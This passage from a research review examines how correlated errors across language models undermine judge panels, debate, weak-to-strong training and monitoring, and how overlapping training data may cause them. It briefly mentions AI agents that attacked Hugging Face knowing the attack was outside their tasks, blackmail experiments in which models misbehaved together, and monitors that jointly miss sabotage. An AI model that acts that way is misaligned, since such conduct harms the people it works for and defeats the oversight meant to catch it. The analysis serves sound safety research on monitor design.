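independent estimates. Single answers from two different small models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.7.

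### Writing with no right answer

Some researchers have compared models' answers to requests that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They used software to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

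As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers, which had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that most of those pairs answer different requests, so they share neither topic nor format. Any two sensible answers to the same request would look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The range that Jiang and colleagues found between models starts at almost exactly that level.

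Part of the effect survives, since pairs of answers in the original work exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But that comparison uses answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the river is the dominant metaphor for time, and they found it in 90 per cent of the time metaphors that the original researchers shared with them. Its dominance does not show that AI models are unusually uniform, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and neither team measured how often people do so today.

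In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, another for a chain of associated words, and the third for ten words as unrelated as possible. Most of the answers are lists of words or short ideas, so a shared writing style affects the results less than it would in an essay. The models scored as well as people or better on individual originality, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Wenger and Kenett used only one model from each of seven families in their statistical tests, so similarity within families cannot explain the result. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

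These results are good evidence that models share habits, but models that share habits may not make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether they do. They had 38 models answer open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Among equally capable pairs, those whose writing was closer in meaning were no more likely to give the same wrong answers.

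Tieman and Markou also measured similarity with a file compressor, which can shrink two texts further together than separately if the same patterns occur in both. They adjusted for how often each character appears, so that only similarities in ordering remained. Pairs of models whose texts were more alike by this measure shared more errors, though the association was weak (a rank correlation of about −0.2 between distance and shared errors). Uniform opinions or metaphors are therefore a poor guide to which models will fail together, and subtler patterns in the text are only slightly better.

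### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Every measure of excess agreement needs a null model, a statistical description of how independent systems would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the choice of null model largely determines the result. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this critique and Kim and colleagues' study.

The null models of Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues leave out the fact that some questions are harder than others. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, that alone can make independent models fail together. To allow for it, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. In this theory, the probability that model j gets item i right is

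Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Once these quantities are fixed, the null model treats each model's success as independent of the others'. Jo and colleagues made every answer option a separate item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong answers. They then measured whatever correlation the null model had failed to predict.

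In their first experiment, they applied this to the HELM and Hugging Face data. When they included question difficulty, the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative, so much of the similarity in the earlier studies could come from the same questions being hard for different models.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues ran the analysis on HELM using only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, and found almost no excess correlation. The method had to infer each question's difficulty from which models got it wrong, so if all the OpenAI models missed a question, the method estimated that it was very hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly, the excess correlation among OpenAI's models appeared.

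The same pattern appeared with simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type, called random forests, looked independent when analysed alone but correlated when other types were included. The method can therefore miss correlation when all the models being compared are alike. If every company's models share a blind spot, the method will attribute the resulting errors to difficult questions, even if most people would find those questions easy.

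A theorem in the same work establishes the extreme case: for any pattern of successes and failures among any number of models, some null model explains all the dependence. One such null model groups the questions by exactly which models got them wrong, which gives at most 32 groups for five models. Within each group, every model's result is certain, so no correlation remains. This null model is useless because it only relabels the failures, but less extreme versions do the same thing to a lesser degree. A second theorem shows that as null models become flexible enough to fit the data ever more closely, the unexplained correlation between any two models falls to zero.

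An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement not to count as evidence of monoculture, and Jo and colleagues recommend checking the result against several defensible null models. They conclude that there is some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, where models formed two clusters that matched who had built them and what they were built from. Specialisation by subject did not explain the clusters. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models are close to independent or so uniform that the method cannot detect the uniformity.

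This dispute affects the explanation for joint failures more than their number. If two monitors miss the same sabotage, it succeeds whether the monitors share a flaw or the sabotage was hard to detect. The cause matters for choosing a fix, because training a model on different data might remove a shared blind spot but would help less with sabotage that any system would struggle to detect.

### Measurements on 2026 models

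Most of the figures so far come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Measurements on newer models are smaller but agree in direction.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on picking the better of two responses and compared their choices with a reference answer. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark. The last two columns follow from the first two, for a pair of models with the group's average accuracy.

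| Judges | Accuracy | Error correlation | Both wrong | If one is wrong, so is the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The most accurate group has the highest correlation, consistent with the trend Goel and colleagues found, although its three models come from three companies. Despite the higher correlation, two of these judges are both wrong on only about 5 per cent of pairs, compared with 16 per cent for the small models, because they make so few errors. But when the first judge is wrong, a second corrects it in only 40 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent among the small models.

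Hossain and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty, using the small models' results to decide which pairs were hard. The average correlation among the six larger models hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is some evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the correlation, though the pairs that are hard for small models may differ from those that are hard for Claude Opus 5.

Mistakes in the reference answers could also produce these results. Suppose 5 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, and two judges each pick the truly worse response 3 per cent of the time, independently. Each judge would appear to be about 92 per cent accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, because both would usually contradict the reference where it was wrong. Nobody has shown that RewardBench contains that many mistakes. Hossain and colleagues flipped some reference answers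 at random and found little effect, but they used the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad references hardly matter.

Individual questions help separate these possibilities. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different families answering 198 graduate-level science questions. All four gave the same wrong answer on six of them, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the official answer was the same quantity expressed per gram. That is closer to a shared convention than to ignorance. In another, the models shared a real misconception about how to count the revolutions of an accelerating object, and all four answered 2,500 instead of 3,536.

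Two other comparisons corrected for chance agreement. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the null model kept each model's tendency to favour particular wrong options instead of assuming random guessing. GPT-4.1 still gave the same wrong answers as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than expected. It matched Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of the 12 questions that both got wrong, compared with about 3 expected by chance, but 12 questions are too few to rule out luck. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 endorsed the same false statements more often than chance would predict on all three datasets.

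Tieman and Markou studied a broader set of 38 models, including GPT-5.6. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected from this baseline. The excess was around 14 per cent of the maximum possible, though it varied widely between pairs. The baseline accounts for tempting answers but uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not fully remove the effect of question difficulty.

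Together, these results make it very unlikely that the newest models err independently. How much of the remaining correlation comes from shared flaws is still uncertain, because no study has yet combined a varied set of 2026 models, reliable reference answers and a full adjustment for difficulty.

### From wrong answers to misconduct

Shared quiz errors are most relevant to monitoring, since models with the same gaps in their knowledge may overlook the same bug or back door. They are much weaker evidence about whether models will commit the same harmful acts. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually does not know the answer, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so filling gaps in their knowledge would not have stopped them. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer makes models' wrong answers more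 alike, whereas Anthropic's tests of its own models showed that misconduct varies widely among models from the same developer. These findings come from different models and measure different things, so they are only weak evidence that similarity in wrong answers is a poor guide to similarity in misconduct.

Shared misconceptions make shared dispositions more plausible but don't show that they exist. If models from rival companies have the same misconception about revolving objects, they probably learned it from similar material, and they might pick up attitudes or habits of conduct in the same way. But developers spend much of post-training trying to change how a model behaves, and they may succeed to different degrees.

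A direct test would put many models through hundreds of varied situations in which they could misbehave and calculate error consistency from their conduct. Researchers could then check whether pairs that share quiz errors also misbehave in the same situations. They would face the null-model problem again, because situations differ in how tempting they are, just as quiz questions differ in difficulty. If the null model accounted for temptation, the five models in the earlier blackmail example would count as independent, even though they would all misbehave together far more often than expected from their average rates.

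## Can one model catch another's mistakes?

Researchers already use judge models to grade other models' answers and to label training data, so they have directly tested whether one model can catch another's mistakes. In most of these tests, the judge has no incentive to mislead anyone. The results therefore show how well a judge can find mistakes, but not whether it would report them if it had such an incentive.

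### Why a judge accepts a wrong answer

A judge without an answer key can work out its own answer and compare. If it has made the same mistake as the model it is grading, the two answers match and the judge marks the wrong answer right. Where only the judge is mistaken, it marks a right answer wrong. It therefore overstates the model's accuracy by

P(both wrong, with the same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right).

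Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of questions and the model on 60 per cent, and both are wrong on 15 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those questions, the average rate on the HELM leaderboard, the judge wrongly accepts 9 per cent of all answers. It wrongly rejects 5 per cent, so it puts the model's accuracy at 64 per cent, which is 4 points too high. If their errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers, the judge would wrongly accept under 3 per cent and wrongly reject 12 per cent. Its estimate would then be about 51 per cent, roughly 9 points too low.

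Kim and colleagues took the most accurate HELM model from each developer and used its answers as the answer key to grade other models. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, most of all those from the same developer, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. Understating the accuracy of stronger models is a problem for supervising a strong model with a weaker one, because the judge rejects correct work that it could not have produced.

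### Judges that read the answer

A judge that reads an answer might notice a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues tested this with 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. The multiple-choice answers gave an independent measure of each model's accuracy and, through CAPA, of its similarity to each judge.

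Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of that reflects accuracy, since a capable judge resembles other capable models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41.

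Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. Mistakes shared by the judge and the model it marks would have the same effect, even without such a preference. The judge might also give higher marks to a familiar style of writing, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations. It also does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. Whatever the cause, choosing a judge from another company is not enough to remove the bias, since the correlation also held across developers.

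Choosing an outside checker does help, though. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check one another's solutions. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the solutions the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. On average, models gained least from checking themselves, more from a checker in the same family and most from one in another family. The gain fell as the solver and the checker became more alike.

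Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. So a developer that uses its strongest model to check its other models may get less protection than it would expect from that model's test scores.

Part of the outsider's advantage may also arise because many recent models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions. Gains depended on the task and were highest for mathematics and logic. Solutions to some of these problems, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to find, so two models that both fail to solve a problem may still be able to reject each other's wrong answers.

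### Learning from a different supervisor

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, as a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

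The students started with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent. Their supervisors, which had already been trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2 per cent. After learning from the supervisors' labels, the students outperformed the supervisors, reaching 82.5 per cent.

Student models gained more on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The accuracy gap between the two models explains much of this, and controlling for it weakened the correlation to −0.35.

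To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each student on the correct answers, which shows roughly what the student can do from its own knowledge. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42 per cent of the questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right. It had probably learned those answers from the supervisor, and a supervisor with the same gaps as the student could not have passed them on. But all of these models are small, and nobody knows whether the same relationship holds when the student is a frontier model.

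### Panels of judges

One way to compensate for a single judge's blind spots is to use several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Its errors also varied less across the models it graded. The gap between its scores and the human graders' scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

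Much of the panel's advantage, however, came from GPT-4's weakness at this task. On one question set, agreement with people (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.63 for GPT-4, 0.76 for the panel and 0.75 for its best member, Claude 3 Haiku. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.73. The judges also had a correct answer to compare with, so any gaps in knowledge they shared mattered less.

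Later work on larger panels is less encouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average judge was wrong on 32.5 per cent of items, the best judge on 28.2 per cent and the panel's majority on 28.0 per cent. Voting therefore removed about a seventh of the average judge's error. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although nobody could have known in advance which judge that would be.

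The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones by the formula for correlated estimates given earlier, while ten labels drawn at random from the human annotators were worth 5.8. Using models from different developers made the panel only slightly more independent, since errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 within a family. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

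Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94 per cent accuracy by voting. That estimate depends on how well it allows for difficult items, the problem that Jo and colleagues raised. When Kohli sorted items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty explained 7 per cent of the shortfall; with ten levels, it explained 13.5 per cent. Difficulty's true share could be larger, because the items that divide people may not be the ones models find hard. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, since on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

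All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9 per cent), whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kind of data and found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes. Choosing the members carefully helped a little. In panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, Li and colleagues swapped up to two strong members with overlapping errors for weaker but more distinctive judges. This raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56 per cent, but accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

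### Different models or more copies

None of these panels shows what a mixture adds over the same number of copies of one model. Even a vote among one model's own attempts removes some errors, because its answers vary. *LLMs as a Jury* makes the comparison using two methods of choosing among 12 candidate answers that Qwen3-235B produced for each problem. One method chose the most common answer. The other chose the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5), each of which had solved the problem without seeing the others' work. The last column of the table gives the share of problems for which none of the 12 candidates was right, so no method of choosing could have succeeded.

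| Benchmark (problems) | Wrong, one model's vote | Wrong, mixed panel | Share of errors removed | No right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (30) | 63.3% | 43.3% | 32% | 43.3% |
| AIME 2025, competition maths (30) | 66.7% | 60.0% | 10% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench, maths (674) | 34.6% | 27.4% | 21% | 20.9% |
| MATH-500, maths (500) | 4.8% | 3.4% | 29% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K, school maths (1,319) | 3.3% | 2.8% | 15% | 2.1% |
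| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 66.7% | 64.1% | 4% | 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 14 subjects (1,000) | 56.2% | 53.8% | 4% | 51.1% |

The panel removed between a tenth and a third of the errors in mathematics but only about 4 per cent in the other two tests. On nearly 20 per cent of all GPQA problems, the single model's vote was wrong even though a right candidate was available, and the panel recovered less than 3 per cent of all problems. One reason is that wrong answers coincide more often in a multiple-choice test than in open-ended mathematics. The GPQA scores deserve some caution because they are surprisingly close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

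Repeated attempts by one model did not do as well as single attempts by different models. On AIME 2024, a vote among 32 answers from a single model was right on 13 of the 30 problems, while a vote among one answer from each of the four models was right on 21. Some of the other models may be better at mathematics, but when the comparison held accuracy fixed, different models still beat repeated attempts by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, which is only about four or five problems.

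Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two attempts by the same model, 0.52 between different models in the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. By the same formula as before, four attempts by one model are equivalent to 1.3 independent attempts, and one attempt from each of four families is equivalent to 1.7. Mixing developers therefore improves on copying one model, but still falls far short of four independent opinions.

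When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time on MATH-500, but only 77 per cent on GPQA and 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Agreement between rival companies' models can therefore be much stronger evidence of a correct answer in one subject than in another.

### Letting the models argue

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with a panel in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them. On hard mathematics problems, final accuracy was 42 per cent for the copies and 71 per cent for the mixed panel. When the copies changed an answer after the first round, the new answer was wrong 89 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent in the mixed panel. In a similar test with GPT-4.1,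 that figure fell less, from 74 per cent for the copies to 59 per cent for the mixed panel.

The newcomer may have helped because it was different or because it was better at mathematics. A fairer test would compare the mixture with a debate among copies of its strongest member. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) did this with small models and found that mixed debates only occasionally beat the best debate among copies. Yet *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), reviewing earlier work, identifies mixing models as the factor most consistently reported to improve debate. Both findings can hold if many of the earlier gains came from adding a stronger model.

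Letting models discuss their answers may add nothing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of communicating AI agents. On average, the agents scored 4.2 points lower than systems that used repeated sampling or a matched budget without communication. In one of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote on the five agents' first answers 74.7 per cent. The debate had led agents to abandon some correct answers. It would therefore be sensible for people who use several models as monitors to collect each model's verdict before it sees the others'.

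## How much of their training data do developers share?

If two developers pretrain on mostly the same text, their models may pick up the same misconceptions and personas before either company starts post-training. The leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose or are required to disclose.

### Disclosure before and after the EU rules

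By one measure, developers voluntarily disclosed less in 2025. Stanford researchers score developers on their openness, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Training data was among the topics companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, since the researchers made several criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

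The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data they used for any one type of content, such as text or images, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site. The news outlet PYMNTS reports that they must also list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of data. For licensed data, a general description is enough.

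Few developers complied early. After an exhaustive search, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) could assess only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, now lists 80 summaries, as well as 46 models for which its researchers could not find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. It has no entry for Alibaba or Moonshot AI, whose Qwen and Kimi models were included in the tests of misconduct.

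AIAL gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer that trains on openly licensed text, gets an A+ on both for one of its summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

### Web crawls

Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, put the archive's size at more than 9.5 petabytes. The peer-reviewed version, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), describes it as making up a large proportion of many models' pretraining data. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive covers only a very small part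 of the web, so developers who rely on it also share its gaps.

At the time, Mozilla complained in *Tell OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft* that outsiders did not know whether Microsoft, Google or Meta trained their AI products on Common Crawl. OpenAI now names Common Crawl in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as does Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Mistral (2026) names it for its small Ministral 3 model. Three other companies name no public dataset: Google in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Meta in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, and SpacexAI, formerly xAI, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

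| Developer (model) | Public datasets named | Data from its own users | Models named as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Common Crawl | ChatGPT and Codex | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 5) | Common Crawl | Chats and coding sessions, with permission | None |
| Google (Gemini 3 Pro family) | None | Google products, including Gemini chats | Gemini 3 family |
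| Meta (Muse Spark) | None | Facebook and Instagram | None |
| SpacexAI (Grok 4.5 and 4.6) | None | Grok chats, X posts, Cursor coding data | Grok 4.3 |

A company that doesn't name Common Crawl in its disclosures may still use it. When SpacexAI was asked to list the large public datasets it used, it wrote only that its data came from "publicly available sources from the Internet".

Advertising is also an unreliable guide to what a model was trained on. Microsoft had promoted its MAI models as trained on clean, commercially licensed data, but The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reports that the company's technical paper listed Common Crawl among the sources. According to Live in the Future, a technology site, Microsoft's own crawler gathered about 1.2 trillion pages, of which 794 billion survived the first filters, and the company then added 24.2 billion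 from Common Crawl. If those secondhand figures are right, Common Crawl supplied about 3 per cent of the pages at that point. Two developers can therefore both report using Common Crawl but depend on it to very different degrees.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpacexAI all run their own crawlers over the public web, and two crawlers that visit the same page collect the same text. The developers' private crawls could therefore overlap heavily even if none of them used a common archive.

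### Reference works, code, books and licensed text

None of the five summaries in the table mentions Wikipedia, though OpenAI lists "reference materials" and Anthropic "predominantly text-based reference sites", which would both fit it. Wikipedia is also small. According to Willison, Wikipedia and other permissively licensed web sources together make up 132 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection from Pleias. That is about 1.3 per cent of 10 trillion tokens, and all five companies report using more text than that. A developer who wanted Wikipedia to make up a larger share of the training text would have to repeat it.

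It is easier to confirm that developers train on public code than to confirm that they use a particular collection of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpacexAI all report training on source code. Microsoft used public code from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of Microsoft's technical paper by the blogger finisky. SpacexAI also trained Grok 4.6 on records of how programmers work in the code editor Cursor, and its rivals may not have this data.

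Anthropic reports that part of its corpus comes from "acquired physical texts", and finisky lists books and journals among Microsoft's sources. Neither source gives titles, so the two companies could have trained on the same books or quite different ones. Most of the disclosures also mention scientific writing. OpenAI crawled academic, research and patent repositories, SpacexAI used "certain scientific text", and Google obtained private datasets on scientific reasoning and mathematics.

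Anthropic, Meta and SpacexAI confirm that they have licensed data from rightsholders, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists licensed data. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no, explaining that it has broader partnerships that can include access to archives. None of the five names a licensor, so these disclosures don't show whether the developers licensed the same archives, which would make their training data more alike, or signed exclusive deals, which would make it more different.

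Court cases can reveal sources that the summaries omit. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AIAL found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which sites the company had scraped. None of the summaries AIAL examined in August mentioned any data source disputed in a lawsuit over AI training. An allegation does not prove that a model was trained on the disputed text, but a case that reaches the evidence stage may force the company to disclose whether it was.

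### How the same crawl becomes different text

Developers discard much of what they collect and then decide how heavily to weight the rest. One simple way to measure the result is to add up, over every piece of text, the smaller of the two shares it has in the two developers' training:

overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the fractions of each developer's training devoted to text i. The overlap is 1 for identical mixtures and 0 for corpora with nothing in common.

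Suppose developer A trains on 70 per cent web text, 20 per cent code and 10 per cent books, while developer B trains on 40, 50 and 10 per cent. Even if both draw on the same web pages, programs and books, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. If filtering leaves only half of each developer's web text in common, the overlap falls to 0.5. If A then devotes a fifth of its training to private user data and shrinks everything else in proportion, the overlap falls to 0.44.

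Quality filters can increase or reduce the overlap. If two developers each keep a tenth of the same crawl and choose independently, they will share only a tenth of what each keeps. If their filters rank pages identically, they will keep the same pages. Real filters probably fall in between, since most developers want clear, informative text and no spam. Some developers also use a version of Common Crawl that someone else has already filtered, such as C4 or FineWeb.

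The disclosures contain one clear example of a shared filter. OpenAI and SpacexAI both consult the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude, and according to finisky, Microsoft does too. Website owners can make training corpora less alike by giving different crawlers different instructions. For example, a newspaper that admits OpenAI's GPTBot but blocks Anthropic's ClaudeBot makes the two companies' corpora differ slightly more.

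Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, can also raise or lower the overlap. If half of each corpus consisted of popular articles that both developers hold in ten copies, and the other half of pages that only one of them has, keeping a single copy of each article would cut the overlap from 50 per cent to about 9. If the unshared pages were the ones held in ten copies instead, deduplication would raise the overlap to about 91 per cent.

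The languages in the training data also vary, but the companies give too little detail to judge how much. Anthropic mentions Basque, Breton and Korean, and OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" and substantial use of other languages, but neither gives proportions. The size bands on the EU form don't help. The blogger Maynard points out that the top band has no upper limit, so it includes both GPT-5.5 and an open model with three billion parameters.

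### Stories about rebellious machines

Writing about AI systems that rebel or deceive people could affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Amodei worries about the effect of science fiction, but none of the five summaries mentions a filter for such stories. The filters they describe target illegal content, personal information, piracy and low quality. OpenAI, Google and SpacexAI also mention "safety" filtering, which could in principle cover fiction about AI, but they don't define it.

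Measures of shared documents would understate this influence. Two developers could buy different novels and still both end up with thousands of stories in which a machine turns on its makers. Different documents can also contain the same factual mistakes. The misconception about revolving objects that four rival models shared could have come from different textbooks that all explain the subject badly.

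Recent models' training data may also include accounts of real misconduct by AI. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as August 2026, and Anthropic collected some of Claude Opus 5's as late as July, so both corpora could include coverage of the 2025 blackmail experiments. Google gives Gemini 3 Pro a knowledge cut-off of January 2025, before those experiments became public. If training on such accounts makes a model more likely to imitate the misconduct, newer models would share a risk that Gemini 3 Pro, as originally trained, did not have. Experiments that alter the material about AI in a training corpus could test whether it does.

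### Text written by earlier models

The second kind is text that AI models wrote and people posted online. Crawlers collect it along with everything else, so a developer may train on a rival's outputs without meaning to. In a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that some of the pages it crawled contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. It adds that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining.

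AI-written text in training data is a plausible common cause of failures because a few widely used chatbots produce much of the AI text that people post. If one of them tends to flatter users or make a particular mistake, its answers could carry that trait into several rival developers' training data. Even a small share can be a lot of text, since a thousandth of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 10 billion tokens. But the trait would make models fail together only if it was common in those answers and survived both the rest of pretraining and the developers' later corrections.

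Crawl dates give a rough idea of how much chatbot text the training data contains. SpacexAI reports crawling from January 2024 and Anthropic from March 2024, both more than a year after ChatGPT's release, although many of the pages they crawled will be older than the release. Common Crawl goes back to 2008, and its early snapshots contain almost no chatbot text. AIAL found that most developers who use Common Crawl do not disclose which version they used, so outsiders can't tell how much of that data predates ChatGPT.

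Developers can try to remove AI-generated text from their training data. Finisky reports that Microsoft detects and deletes such text from the sources it collects and adds no synthetic text of its own in pretraining. None of the five companies in the table estimates how much of its crawled text was written by AI.

Synthetic text that a developer generates on purpose can instead reduce the overlap in training data. When OpenAI trains on the outputs of its GPT models, Google on Gemini's and SpacexAI on Grok's, each company adds material that its rivals mostly lack. However, OpenAI also reports using unnamed "third-party models", and Meta mentions only "a collection of generative AI models". If any of those belong to a competitor, the synthetic data would link the two companies' models through deliberate distillation.

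### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Outsiders can be confident that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft have all used Common Crawl, and that the largest American developers all crawl the public web. Treating their training data as independent would therefore be unreasonable. Calculating the percentage of text they share would require knowing which pages each company kept and how it weighted them.

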